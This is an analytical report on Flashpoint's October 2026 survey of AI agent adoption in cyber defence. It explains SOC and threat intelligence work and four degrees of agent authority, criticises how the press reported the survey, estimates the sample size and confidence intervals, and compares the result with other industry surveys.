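# Flashpoint's 2026 survey on AI agents in cyber defence, and how it compares with other evidence

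## What AI agents do in cyber defence

Cyber defence means keeping attackers out of an organisation's computer systems and limiting the damage when they get in. Most of the work is reading and assessing logs, alerts and reports about criminal groups, and there are usually more of these than staff can get through. Defenders have begun to hand part of this work to AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over several steps, using tools and choosing each step themselves. Some agents only gather information, while others can lock an account or disconnect a computer from the network.

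Flashpoint sells threat intelligence (information about attackers and their methods) to businesses and governments. In October 2026 it published a survey in which 25% of cybersecurity teams said they use AI agents for cyber defence in production, meaning in daily operations rather than in a pilot or evaluation. How much an outsider can learn from such an answer depends on which team uses the agent and what the agent is allowed to do.

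### Two groups of defenders

The security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them, whether or not it works from a dedicated room. CyberDefenders' *What Is a SOC?*, a glossary entry from a training company, describes it as a function that an organisation runs, usually day and night. The *SANS SOC Survey 2025*, from the SANS Institute, a large training body for security staff, found that 79% of SOCs operated around the clock and that the most common size for a fully staffed SOC was two to ten people. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one analyst on duty at all times takes more than four full-time employees, and a SOC of ten has perhaps two analysts on duty at any moment.

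The work of a security operations centre (SOC) consists largely of handling alerts. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) found that nearly all of the 444 security professionals who responded work in SOCs that sort and escalate alerts. Asked what triggers a response, 86% named alerts from the protection software on individual machines and 77% named problems reported by users.

A threat intelligence team tells the rest of its organisation which attackers and methods to prepare for. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University describes the work as collecting, comparing, analysing and passing on information about threats and the people behind them. The team might produce a list of internet addresses that a ransomware group uses, or a briefing for executives on who is attacking their industry. SOCs use this material mainly to respond to incidents (68% in Crowley's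 survey) and to hunt for intruders who have set off no alarm (61%). Only 26% of chief information security officers say that it drives their decisions, according to the SANS Institute's *91% of CISOs Value Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026).

A security operations centre (SOC) monitors current activity on its organisation's own network and can intervene there. A threat intelligence team studies threats outside the network and produces advice. An agent working for the threat intelligence team will mostly search and summarise, and its mistakes end up in a document. An agent in the SOC works close to controls that can stop a business from operating.

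Threat intelligence and the security operations centre (SOC) can overlap within an organisation. *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a handbook from MITRE, an American not-for-profit research organisation, lists threat intelligence among the SOC's own functions. The SANS Institute (2024) found that 52% of organisations had a dedicated threat intelligence team, the highest share its survey had recorded. The full results, *SANS CTI Survey 2024* (2024), show that members of those teams often hold another role, such as SOC analyst. In many organisations, the same person could therefore answer a survey for either group.

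### One login alert, handled three ways

An example from CyberDefenders illustrates the whole subject, with three clues to a possible attack appearing in three different tools. At three in the morning, a service account (one used by a program rather than a person) signs in from a country where the company does no business, then starts listing the contents of shared folders. Minutes earlier, the protection software on a computer flagged a suspicious process. The firewall recorded an outgoing connection to a web domain registered only the day before.

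Detection comes first, and it works the same way whether a person or an AI agent handles the alert. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), guidance from the Australian government's cyber security agency, explains that a security information and event management (SIEM) platform usually collects logs from across the network, applies rules and filters to them, and raises an alert when something matches. Here the rule might flag any service account that signs in from outside a short list of countries. It would also flag a supplier who had moved a server abroad without telling anyone, which would be a false positive, an alert about harmless activity.

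Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes a two-week period in which the security company's systems recorded 11.8 trillion events across its customers. Simple matching, correlation rules and purpose-built statistical models reduced these to 81,573 high and critical alerts, an average of fewer than 50 per organisation. Sophos places the large language models that drive today's agents after these detectors, to investigate what they have picked out.

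A human analyst at Level 1, the first and most routine layer of SOC work, opens the alert and triages it, deciding whether to dismiss it or investigate. The analyst checks what the account is for, whether it has ever signed in from abroad, who owns the address, and whether the threat intelligence team has a note on it. Nothing explains the login, so the analyst passes the alert to a more senior colleague for investigation, which takes longer. The colleague pulls the records from the computer and the firewall, sees that the three clues belong together, and works out which folders the intruder has opened. The next step is containment, which limits the attack by blocking the address, disabling the account or isolating the machine. Disabling a service account also stops any program that depends on it, so a careful analyst may wake the program's owner first.

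All this takes time that SOCs often lack. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) cites a global study in which SOC teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them. *AgentSOC* (2026), which proposes a design for an agent-run SOC, gives a similar figure of nearly 70% of alerts not investigated further. Both papers take these numbers from earlier studies. The daily total is far higher than Sophos's 50 alerts per organisation in a fortnight, but Sophos counted only the serious alerts that had passed its filters. How overloaded a SOC is therefore depends a good deal on how well alerts are filtered before they reach it.

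**Scripted automation** is security software that follows rules written in advance and doesn't choose its own steps. The usual product is called security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR), and its rules come in "playbooks". For the login alert, a playbook might look up the address on a list of known hostile addresses, block it if it is listed, and open a ticket either way. The script finishes in seconds, and it is easy to check because it does the same thing every time. But it will connect the login to the newly registered domain only if its author anticipated that combination. It will also block the supplier's relocated server if that server's address is on the list. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a SOAR platform that acts on ordinary network activity may significantly disrupt services, and it advises organisations to make sure their alerts are accurate before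 they automate any response.

**An AI agent.** The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes an agentic system as a language model joined to external tools, data sources, memory and a planning process. Six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote it together. Suppose the SOC gives such a system the login alert and asks it to find out whether the sign-in is hostile. The agent queries the account's history and finds no foreign login in the past year, so it checks the computer and finds the flagged process. The process had opened a network connection, so the agent queries the firewall next and finds the day-old domain. It then writes up the incident and attaches the evidence. Nobody set the order of these steps in advance, and the agent chose each query based on the previous result. If the history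 had shown a supplier's notice about a server move, the agent could have looked for confirmation of the move and closed the alert.

The same guidance separates agents from generative AI, which produces text or images for a person to use. A chatbot that explains an alert when an analyst pastes it in is generative AI. It becomes part of an agent once software lets it run its own queries and act on the results.

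An agent that chooses its own steps can choose bad ones, and it lacks some of the knowledge a human colleague picks up on the job. According to Sophos, most agents in production start fresh in every session. They have no record that the same alert turned out to be harmless yesterday, or that blocking a certain range of addresses last month cut off the company's own remote workers.

### Four degrees of authority

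*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) proposes a governance scheme with an "allowed autonomy level", which records what an organisation has authorised an agent to do, regardless of what the agent is technically able to do. Four degrees of allowed autonomy are enough for cyber defence, and the table applies them to the login alert.

| Degree of authority | What the agent does | What is left to the analyst |
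|---|---|---|
| Looks things up | Fetches the account's history, the owner of the address and any intelligence on the domain | Judging the evidence and taking every action |
| Recommends | Concludes that the login is hostile and proposes disabling the account | Deciding, and disabling the account by hand |
| Acts after human approval | Prepares the change and carries it out once a person confirms it | Confirming or refusing |
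| Acts alone | Disables the account and reports that it has done so | Reviewing afterwards, and reversing mistakes |

Published scales divide the range at slightly different points. Mohsin and colleagues adapted theirs from the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. It runs from fully manual work to decision support, which covers the first two rows of the table, then to action with human approval, and finally to two stages of acting alone. In the first of these two stages, analysts supervise the system and step in when it flags something unusual, and in the second they only audit it from time to time. Some safeguards don't involve a person. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), another SOC design, permits reversible containment only after a second agent, a "critic", has validated the step. Under the table's definition, this is still an agent acting alone, because no human confirms the step beforehand.

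Some common tasks fall at one point on the scale. Information retrieval, for example, only involves looking things up. Alert prioritisation, where the agent ranks the queue, is harder to place. It is formally a recommendation, since the analyst can still open the alerts in any order. But in a SOC that leaves two thirds of its alerts unread, the lowest-ranked alerts are ignored, so the agent has in effect dismissed them. Triage is hard to place for the same reason. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) includes a prototype that adds background to each alert, such as how important the affected machine is, and then has a language model answer "escalate" or "close" with its reasons. A control layer restricts the prototype to read-only actions, so it cannot change anything on the network, but if it wrongly closes an alert, a real attack could go unexamined.

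Blocking an IP address, the numerical label of a machine on the internet, can fall under any of the upper three degrees. On a scale from 0 (manual) to 1 (full autonomy), Mohsin and colleagues rate blocking a known malicious address at 0.8 to 1.0 and investigating an attack through a previously unknown software flaw at 0.1 to 0.3. These ratings are the researchers' judgements about what is suitable, and they did not measure what SOCs permit.

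Disabling an account is a more serious step, and most advice keeps a person involved because a mistake can halt legitimate work. Recorded Future, which like Flashpoint sells threat intelligence, would let agents close a harmless ticket but not revoke the credentials of a live system, which it places at the opposite end of the range of risk (*The Threat Isn't the Frontier Model*, 2026). The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also recommends human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions, with more autonomy only as confidence grows. The need for approval also depends on the target. In examples from Mohsin and colleagues, a system may isolate an ordinary compromised computer by itself, but an analyst must confirm before it isolates a critical server.

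An organisation that says it is "using agentic AI" may therefore mean any of the four degrees, or several for different tasks. *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* (Palmer, 2026), a trade press report on the Flashpoint survey, lists tasks that respondents' agents do in production or in pilots, from information retrieval and alert prioritisation to blocking IP addresses and updating blacklists. A company whose agent fetches background on suspicious domains and one whose agent changes the firewall unsupervised would both answer "yes".

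Respondents may also have different kinds of software in mind. Playbooks could block listed addresses and update blacklists before anyone sold agents to do it. Researchers sometimes blur this distinction too. To illustrate AI that acts with human approval, Mohsin and colleagues describe a SOAR platform that starts an isolation workflow when it detects malware and then waits for an analyst, which a fixed script can also do. A "no" can also mislead, since a customer that outsources monitoring may not know whether an analyst, a script or an agent does the contractor's triage. Crowley lists round-the-clock monitoring, sometimes bought as a first-line triage service, among the functions that organisations most commonly outsource.

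## What the Flashpoint survey found and how far it can be trusted

Flashpoint published *The Enterprise Threat Intelligence Report: 2026* on 13 October 2026. It reports a survey of organisations with threat intelligence programmes, covering their teams' problems, expected budgets and plans for AI agents. Flashpoint (2026) released the similarly named *Global Threat Intelligence Report* in March. That report is about attackers and draws on data that Flashpoint collects, such as 3.3 billion stolen login credentials, rather than a survey of defenders.

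### The published figures

Gibson's *Threat intelligence teams turn to agentic AI as cyberthreats accelerate* (2026) gives the fullest press account of the results. Palmer adds the share of organisations with no plans for agents and the share expecting a small budget rise. The table combines the two accounts.

| Subject | Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI agents | In production | 25% |
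| | Piloting | 20% |
| | Planning adoption within 12 to 24 months | 35% |
| | No plans | 20% |
| Main problems | Alert noise and false positives | 65% |
| | Too little analyst time | 55% |
| | Gaps in the integration of security products | 50% |
| Threat intelligence budget over the next 12 months | Rising by 10% or more | 35% |
| | Rising by less than that | 15% |
| | Roughly flat | 40% |
| | Falling | 0% |
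| Conditions for investing in agents | Demonstrable time savings, or more reach for each analyst | 55% |
| | A proof of concept or pilot first | 35% |

The percentages for the four answers on adoption add up to 100%, so each organisation falls into one group. Those for the three problems add up to 170%, so respondents could name more than one. Those for the budget answers add up to only 90%, and neither Gibson nor Palmer accounts for the other 10% of respondents, who perhaps didn't know or preferred not to answer.

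Sellers of agents promise to solve these problems. The most common condition for buying an agent, that it saves time or extends what an analyst can cover, corresponds to the second problem on the list. Both figures are 55%, but Flashpoint has not shown whether the same respondents gave both answers. Poor integration, however, limits what an agent can do, because it can't follow an attack from one tool to the next if the products don't connect. Some of the half who complain of poor integration may be unable to make much use of an agent yet, whatever they think of the technology.

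Palmer lists several tasks for agents in production or pilots, including retrieving information, monitoring suspicious traffic and blocking IP addresses. Some organisations let AI take automated action that directly affects security operations, though Palmer reports that many are wary of giving an agent so much authority. Palmer gives no percentages for these tasks, so the number of organisations that let an agent block addresses could be anywhere from one to most of those using agents. It is also unclear whether a person has to approve the block.

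Blocking addresses is normally the job of the security operations centre (SOC), so it is an odd task to find in a survey of threat intelligence teams. Some respondents probably hold both roles or answered for their whole security department. If so, the 25% covers more than threat intelligence work.

It is also hard to tell how common the objections to agents are, because there are no percentages. Gibson names a lack of demonstrable value and unpredictable costs among the most common barriers to investment, and Palmer adds data leakage, auditability, regulation and control over workflows. One respondent told Flashpoint that "an agent that's confidently wrong is worse than one that's slow". This is evidence of only one defender's view, but the press has quoted it as though many shared it.

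### How one survey produced opposite headlines

Palmer's article appeared in Infosecurity Magazine on the day the survey was published, with a headline describing defenders as "reluctant to deploy" agents. A day later, Gibson wrote on the South African site IT-Online that threat intelligence teams "turn to" them. The description above Sandle's (2026) Digital Journal article of 15 October, *Can businesses trust autonomous AI to defend them from cyber threats?*, emphasised that "almost half" of organisations were already using or piloting agents.

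All three had the same numbers. If only production use counts, 75% of organisations have not deployed agents. Production use and pilots together come to 45%, and including organisations with plans raises the total to 80%. Most of the difference in tone comes from which of these groups are counted.

Of every fifteen organisations in the 75% without agents in production, four are piloting them, seven have plans and four have no plans. "Reluctant" describes the last four well enough, but it is an odd word for those running pilots, and for the seven with plans it depends on why they are waiting. Palmer attributes the majority's reluctance to concerns about effectiveness. But the published results don't link any organisation's lack of an agent to its reasons, so a team waiting for next year's budget would look the same in the figures as one that distrusts the technology. The 35% who want a pilot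 first aren't strong evidence of reluctance either. Gibson reports that threat intelligence leaders apply the same investment standards to agents as to other technologies, so these respondents may be describing how they buy any software.

The headline's "turn to" also implies a change over time, but neither Gibson nor Palmer gives a figure for an earlier year. The headline would be right if 10% of the same organisations had used agents in production in 2025, but wrong if 30% had, because teams would then be turning away from them. The pilots and plans suggest growth, but plans made one or two years ahead often change, and the survey can't show how many of these will lead to production use.

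It is also unclear what the 35% have committed to. Gibson writes that they plan to adopt agents within 12 to 24 months, while Palmer writes that they are only "examining the potential of adoption" over that period. Without the wording of the question, a reader can't tell which version is accurate. If Palmer's is closer to the questionnaire, it is too strong to say that 80% use, pilot or plan to use agents, and the firm result is that 45% already have an agent running somewhere.

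Sandle's description is the most accurate of the three. It gets the sum right, specifies threat intelligence, and links the reluctance to giving machines "unrestricted autonomy" rather than to using them for threat intelligence. A team can be keen to use agents for research and still refuse to let them disable accounts. Palmer's account of respondents who are wary of handing over decisions supports this reading, although no published figure shows how many they are. Another article by Sandle, *AI is now accelerating cyber threats faster than security teams can absorb* (2026), was published four minutes earlier. It cites new research, probably the same survey, as evidence that security teams lack capacity as much as technology. The complaints about alert noise and analyst time would fit with a lack of capacity.

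According to Gibson's article, 75% of teams are still evaluating where agents can deliver value. That figure covers every respondent without an agent in production: the 20% who are piloting, the 35% with plans and the 20% with no plans. Piloting is a form of evaluation, and those with plans may be evaluating or may already have decided. But those with no plans don't intend even to test an agent, according to Palmer, so at most 55% of respondents are evaluating agents in any ordinary sense. Palmer describes the same 75% as having "yet to fully investigate" deployment, but then reports that some of them are running pilots.

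The 25% figure has been reported as three different claims. In Gibson's wording, 25% of organisations use agents in production "to power their threat intelligence teams". Palmer writes more broadly of cybersecurity teams and their active defence strategy. The summary attached to the article also drops the word "agentic", so the claim becomes that only a quarter of security teams have deployed AI of any kind. Under Gibson's wording, a company that runs an agent for alert triage in its SOC but none in its threat intelligence team should answer no. So should a company whose analysts use a chatbot to summarise reports, even though it uses AI. The 25% figure is therefore likely to be too low as a count of all defenders with any AI tool.

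The population is also narrow because only about half of organisations have a dedicated threat intelligence team, according to the SANS Institute. Those that can pay for one probably have larger security budgets than average and may be quicker to try new tools. This would make the survey's adoption figure higher than the level for organisations in general. The error in the previous paragraph has the opposite effect, but the two may not cancel out.

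Palmer reports that over half of respondents expect a significant budget increase to help them investigate agents. The figures in the article don't support this. Exactly half of respondents expect any rise, including 15% who expect a rise of 10% at most. Gibson describes the money as the budget for threat intelligence as a whole, and says growing budgets are paying for coverage of AI-related threats, extra intelligence feeds and modules, and development of the wider programme.

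Covering AI-related threats means studying what attackers do with AI. The respondents' examples include detecting deepfakes (synthetic video or audio of real people) and tracking how AI speeds up attacks on software flaws. A human analyst could do this work without AI tools, so although half of these programmes expect more money, the budget answers don't show whether any of it will go to AI agents. Flashpoint's chief executive, Josh Lefkowitz, said the research shows that security leaders are "ready to invest", but the published conditions for investment describe what would persuade respondents to buy an agent, not how many intend to.

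### How many people answered

Neither Gibson nor Palmer gives the number of respondents or explains how Flashpoint found them. They also omit the survey dates, the respondents' job titles and the exact questions.

Other surveys provide at least some of this. The SANS Institute based its 2026 threat intelligence survey on 401 qualified professionals, who answered between November 2025 and January 2026. Flashpoint's competitor Recorded Future had 615 respondents for its *2025 State of Threat Intelligence*. *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026*, from Darktrace, which sells AI security products, names AimPoint Group as the polling firm that helped run it and reports a sample of 1,540 people in 14 countries. It also breaks respondents down by role. Only 8% were operators, analysts or incident responders, and most held leadership posts, so the survey mainly records the views of managers. Readers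 of Flashpoint's survey can't tell whether respondents work with agents every day or only approve their purchase.

The figures themselves contain a clue to the size of the sample. Every one is a multiple of 5. In a sample of 20, each person accounts for exactly 5 percentage points, so every result has to be a multiple of 5. The reported shares would then stand for small groups of people:

- 5 with agents in production, 4 piloting, 7 planning and 4 without plans;
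- 13 who complained of alert noise, 11 of too little analyst time and 10 of poor integration;
- 7 expecting a budget rise of 10% or more, 3 a smaller one and 8 no real change;
- 11 who want to see time savings or greater reach, and 7 who want a pilot first.

If everyone answered every question, no smaller sample could give the reported percentages. With 10 respondents, for example, 25% would be two and a half people.

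If several hundred people had answered and Flashpoint had rounded to the nearest whole percentage, as most pollsters do, it is unlikely that every figure would be a multiple of 5 by chance. The table above has eleven non-zero figures that are free to vary, leaving out the 20% with no plans because it follows from the other three adoption shares. About one whole number in five is a multiple of 5, so if the eleven figures were independent, the chance that all of them were multiples of 5 would be 1 in 5¹¹, or roughly one in 49 million. In a sample of 40, each person would be worth 2.5 points, so all eleven groups would have to contain an even number of people. On the same assumption, the chance of that is one in 2,048.

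Another possibility is that Flashpoint rounded its results to the nearest 5% to make them easier to read. A survey of 800 people would then look the same in print as a survey of 20. The tidy totals don't help much in deciding between the two explanations, because four adoption shares rounded this way would still add up to exactly 100% about two times in three. Palmer's "over half" could reflect an unrounded figure such as 51%, or it could be a slip.

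A sample of about 20 is a simpler explanation than rounding, because surveys of this kind don't usually round to the nearest 5%. Crowley's survey of SOC staff, for instance, gives its results to the nearest 1%. But this is an inference from the pattern of the numbers, which Flashpoint could confirm or refute by publishing its sample size.

The difference matters a great deal for the headline result. Statisticians express the uncertainty of a sample with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 random samples. The familiar way to work it out for a percentage does badly with small samples, so the intervals here use a method named after the statistician Edwin Wilson. It keeps every possible true share *p* that is close enough to the observed share *p̂* to make the result unsurprising in a sample of *n* people:

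|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For 5 people out of 20, *p̂* is 0.25. If the true share were only 11%, samples of 20 would typically miss it by about 7 percentage points (the standard error, given by the square root in the formula). The observed 25% is 14 points away, or about two standard errors, so 11% is close to the lowest share consistent with the result. The same calculation for the highest share gives 47%. If 25 people out of 100 had given the same answer, the interval would run from about 17.5% to 34%.

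| Finding | Published share | Interval if 20 people answered | Interval if 100 people answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in production | 25% | 11% to 47% | 17.5% to 34% |
| In production or piloting | 45% | 26% to 66% | 36% to 55% |
| No plans | 20% | 8% to 42% | 13% to 29% |
| Troubled by alert noise and false positives | 65% | 43% to 82% | 55% to 74% |
| Expecting a smaller budget | 0% | 0% to 16% | 0% to 4% |

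With 20 respondents, the true share of such organisations with agents in production could be anywhere from one in nine to nearly one in two. Another survey could report 15% or 40% without contradicting Flashpoint's. The true figure behind "almost half" could be anywhere from a quarter to two thirds. The order of the complaints is no more certain, since too little analyst time and poor integration would differ by only one respondent. The number of organisations in production and the number in pilots would also differ by only one. The finding that nobody expects a budget cut is compatible with cuts at one organisation in seven.

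With 100 respondents, the estimates would be more precise. It would be clear that only a minority of teams use agents in production and that most have trouble with alert noise. It would still be uncertain whether a majority uses or pilots agents.

These intervals are also optimistic, because they assume that Flashpoint drew its respondents at random from all organisations with threat intelligence programmes, which companies surveying their market can seldom do. If Flashpoint asked its own customers, it reached organisations that already pay for outside intelligence and may have heard its pitch for AI. If it recruited through a webinar or newsletter about AI, people with strong opinions for or against agents were probably more likely to reply. Several people at one organisation may also have answered, which would count its agent more than once. A larger sample would narrow the intervals but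 would not correct these biases.

A survey of 20 people can still be useful. If Flashpoint interviewed 20 heads of threat intelligence at length, it could have learned a good deal about what they want from an agent and what worries them. Such interviews are good at uncovering reasons that a questionnaire would miss, and the respondent's remark about confident errors is the sort of material they produce. They are much weaker evidence of how common each reason is, and estimating a percentage for the whole industry requires a sample designed for that purpose.

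### Flashpoint's own agents

Flashpoint has a commercial interest in the survey's results. On 18 November 2026, five weeks after publishing the survey, it announced its own AI agents and cited the survey in the announcement. In an August 2025 press release for the Black Hat security conference, Flashpoint (2025) had already promised to introduce agentic AI during 2026.

The product, Flashpoint Agentic AI, runs inside the company's existing platforms for analysts. Flashpoint describes a chat tool that investigates a single question in several steps, following leads through the Flashpoint sources the customer can access and returning findings with links to those sources. Other agents run on a schedule in the background. They write intelligence briefings and regular reports, set up and triage alerts, and keep the team's list of intelligence requirements up to date. Customers buy the agents separately,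 whereas the licence for Flashpoint's ordinary products includes AI help with search and summaries.

Flashpoint lists no containment tasks, such as blocking an address. On the scale of authority in the previous section, the agents mostly look things up and make recommendations. The listed tasks resemble the milder uses in the survey and do not include the ones that alarmed respondents most.

Flashpoint has expanded the role it wants agents to play. In 2025 it wrote that its agents would automate structured, repeatable tasks and weren't built to "run workflows autonomously". Its product page now describes agents that carry out multi-step workflows on the team's behalf, while analysts still set the direction. Flashpoint presents the change as a move from helping with the work to doing it.

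An interest in selling agents could bias the survey in either direction, most obviously upwards. Hesitant buyers who see high adoption and rising budgets may conclude that their competitors are already adopting agents, and Lefkowitz's remark about leaders who are ready to invest encourages the same conclusion. A company could get a high figure by defining agents broadly or by surveying customers who were already interested in them.

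But a low figure can also help a company sell agents. If only a quarter of teams use them, most of the market is still open to a company about to launch a product. And if the other teams hold back because they doubt the output, a seller can present its own agents as the ones that meet the higher standard. Lefkowitz said that buyers want to know where agents improve their work, whether they can trust the output, and where human judgement has to remain. The AI principles Flashpoint published in 2025 address similar concerns: clear value for the customer, support for human expertise, and output that users can trace back to the underlying data. Flashpoint's *AI trust and the future of threat intelligence* promotes a "human-led, AI-scaled" model, in which people review what the machines produce.

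The findings match Flashpoint's sales message, but that doesn't show that Flashpoint bent the results. A company that talks to threat intelligence teams every week should know what they want and build products that address their complaints. Flashpoint's commercial interest may have influenced the presentation more than the answers. Gibson's list of key findings gives the shares of organisations that use, pilot and plan for agents, but it omits the fifth with no plans, counting them only among the 75% who are "still evaluating". That wording presents every organisation that hasn't adopted agents as a possible customer for Flashpoint's.

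## What other surveys of defenders report

In more than a dozen other surveys of defenders from 2025 and 2026, headline figures for AI adoption range from 8% to 87%. Flashpoint's figure of 25% for agents in production is near the bottom of that range. The figures differ so widely mainly because the surveys measured different things, from an analyst's occasional use of a chatbot to software that isolates machines by itself.

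### Surveys that asked about agents

Strike48, a brand of Devo Technology that sells AI agents for SOCs, asked the question closest to Flashpoint's: "Where are you today with AI agents in your security operations?" (*2026 State of Agentic Security*, 2026). Strike48's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2026) reports that in May 2026, 36% of 100 security leaders had agents in production for a single use case and 46% were researching or evaluating them. The respondents were chief information security officers (CISOs), their deputies and security directors at large and mid-sized companies.

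Strike48's 36% doesn't contradict Flashpoint's 25%. Strike48 had 100 respondents, so the 95% confidence interval for its figure runs from 27% to 46%. Even if Flashpoint had also asked 100 people, chance could produce an 11-point gap. In addition, the leaders Strike48 surveyed answered for security operations as a whole rather than for threat intelligence.

Strike48 put more weight on its finding that 84% of the leaders agreed that agents should do Level 1 work, but only 22% were ready to fully automate even the most basic Level 1 tasks. The company calls this a 62-point gap between what leaders believe and what they will deploy. Part of the gap is support for human approval, because a leader who wants an agent to triage every alert and an analyst to check each verdict would agree that agents should do the work but would not be ready to automate it fully.

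Darktrace got a much higher figure with a looser question. It listed seven types of AI and asked respondents which ones their organisation used in its security tools. Darktrace reports that 77% chose generative AI and 67% chose agentic AI. The questionnaire explained agentic AI only with the example of "autonomous security operations".

The 67% is weak evidence about agents, because other answers to the same question suggest that many respondents didn't know what was in their tools. Today's generative AI runs on neural networks, yet 77% reported generative AI and 44% said that their organisation did not use deep learning or neural networks, so at least 21% of all respondents must have given contradictory answers. In addition, 42% reported generative adversarial networks, a specialised technique best known for making synthetic images. Darktrace itself suspects that some respondents misidentified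 the types of AI, and that executives and managers may be more susceptible to vendors' hype.

The research company Gartner defines agents more strictly. In *Hype Cycle for Security Operations, 2026* (2026), its analysts estimate that "AI SOC agents", stand-alone systems that work across an organisation's security tools, have reached 1% to 5% of their potential market. They estimate 20% to 50% for AI assistants, which are generative features inside a single product. Gartner says many features sold as agents are really assistants. The figures appear in Dropzone AI's *Our Take on the 2026 Gartner Hype Cycle for Security Operations* (2026). Dropzone AI sells a stand-alone agent, so it had little reason to understate how common such agents are.

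The stricter definition leaves out some genuine agents. An agent built into one vendor's platform that investigates only that platform's alerts can still choose its own steps. Flashpoint's agents, for example, work inside Flashpoint's own products. The share of organisations with any agent is therefore probably higher than 5%, but how much higher depends on how many of these built-in features are really agents.

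Gartner had published a much larger figure a year earlier. MSSP Alert's *Hype Cycle for Security Operations, 2025* (2025) quotes a Gartner survey in which 42% of cybersecurity leaders said their organisations were piloting or using AI agents to detect and respond to threats. The trade site TechIntelPro reports the 42% from the same survey as the share piloting or using AI *assistants*. Gartner estimates that assistants are at least four times as common as stand-alone agents in 2026, so it matters a good deal which word the survey used.

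### Surveys that asked about AI in general

The SANS Institute's threat intelligence survey has the respondents most like Flashpoint's. SANS reports that 45% of organisations use AI in their threat intelligence programmes, mainly to summarise data and write reports. *6 Key Findings from the SANS CTI Survey*, by Flare, one of the survey's sponsors, adds that another 32% plan to adopt it.

Flashpoint's results are close to the SANS Institute's, with 45% using or piloting agents and 35% planning to. SANS, however, counted AI of any kind, including chatbots that draft reports, and stopped collecting answers nine months before Flashpoint published. If both surveys are right, threat intelligence teams were about as likely to be using or piloting an agent in October as they had been to use any AI in the winter, which would be fast progress. But some of Flashpoint's respondents may have counted chatbots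 as agents.

Flare's list of uses allows a rough estimate of how many programmes had something like an agent last winter. Flare reports 56% for summarising and report writing, 46% for extracting and tidying data, 45% for automation and workflow, and 42% for AI inside vendors' products. Only 45% of organisations use AI at all, so the 56% can't be a share of everyone who answered. These figures are probably shares of the AI users, which would mean that about 20% of all programmes (45% of 45%) used AI for automation and workflow, the category where agents most obviously belong. Some of those programmes will have had only a script with one AI step, and some agents may have been counted under other headings. Still, 20% in January is reasonably consistent with Flashpoint's 25% in October.

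Figures for SOCs are higher. Crowley asked, "Is AI/ML a defined part of your SOC operations?", where ML stands for machine learning. Of the 444 respondents, 36% said yes and 43% said no but that they were using such tools anyway, which together make up the survey's headline figure of 79%. The other 21% either worked where the tools are prohibited or didn't know. Machine learning includes the statistical detectors that security products have contained for years, so some of the 79% may have no generative AI or agents. In 38% of cases, the SOC used AI features from a vendor's product without customising them.

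In the SANS Institute's separate survey on AI, 78% of 536 practitioners said that their organisation actively uses AI in its cybersecurity strategy (Bromiley, *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*, 2026). Among these users, 21% were still experimenting and 33% had AI in "early production", meaning that they had deployed it but didn't depend on it. The remaining 45% described AI as part of daily operations, as critical to them, or as running with very little oversight. That is 35% of everyone who answered, close to Crowley's 36% with AI in a defined workflow. The most common tools were Microsoft Copilot (53%) and ChatGPT (42%), which many people use as chat assistants.

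ISC2, a non-profit association of security professionals, is the main source here that neither sells agents nor has sponsors who do. ISC2 (2025) reported in July that 30% of the 436 professionals it surveyed worked in teams that had integrated AI security tools into their operations. Another 42% were evaluating or testing such tools, and 10% had no clear plans. ISC2 counted generative AI, agents and conventional security products with AI features together, so the share with agents must have been below 30%. ISC2 (2026) reported similar results from its much larger 2025 workforce study, which Verdict says surveyed 16,020 professionals. In that study, 28% had integrated AI tools, 19% were actively testing them and 22% were in early evaluation.

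The lowest figure in any of the surveys is from the advisory firm KPMG, which asks businesses about AI in general every quarter. *Businesses expand AI's cybersecurity uses as comfort with technology grows* (Geller, 2026) reports from the third-quarter results that only 8% of organisations at the experimentation stage deploy AI-assisted cyber defence. Established users of AI were more likely to do so, so the 8% doesn't represent organisations as a whole. The respondents probably weren't specialists in defence, since KPMG surveyed 2,110 senior executives in 20 countries for the first-quarter edition, according to the Deccan Herald.

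Companies that sell security software also run surveys of this broader kind. Prophet Security, whose product investigates alerts, commissioned one of 250 security leaders and practitioners. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports that 40% run AI in their SOC, 56% are evaluating or piloting it and 4% have ruled it out. The software company Gurucul surveyed more than 700 security leaders. According to BetaNews' *87 percent of organizations are turning to AI-powered SOC tools*, 87% were "deploying, piloting or evaluating" AI tools for the SOC, but only 31% used them across core detection and response work.

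| Survey | Who ran or paid for it | Who answered | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flashpoint, October 2026 | Seller of threat intelligence and, since November, agents | Organisations with threat intelligence programmes; number unpublished | Agents in production | 25% |
| Strike48, May 2026 | Seller of agents | 100 security leaders | Agents in production for a single use case | 36% |
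| Darktrace, 2026 | Seller of AI security products | 1,540 people, mostly in leadership posts | "Agentic AI" in security tools | 67% |
| | | | Generative AI in security tools | 77% |
| Gartner's estimate, from Dropzone AI, June 2026 | Research company | Nobody; analysts' judgement | Stand-alone SOC agents | 1–5% |
| | | | AI assistants inside products | 20–50% |
| SANS Institute, threat intelligence, 2026 | Training body with seven security companies as sponsors | 401 professionals | Any AI in threat intelligence | 45% |
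| Crowley, SOCs, 2026 | Training body with a security company as sponsor | 444 SOC and security staff | Any AI or machine learning | 79% |
| | | | The same, in a defined workflow | 36% |
| Bromiley, AI in security, 2026 | Training body with 14 companies as sponsors | 536 practitioners | Active use of AI in cybersecurity | 78% |
| ISC2, July 2025 | Professional association | 436 professionals | AI security tools integrated into operations | 30% |
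| ISC2, workforce study, 2025 | Professional association | 16,020 professionals | AI tools integrated into operations | 28% |
| KPMG, from Geller, third quarter of 2026 | Advisory firm | Businesses, at the experimentation stage with AI | AI-assisted cyber defence | 8% |
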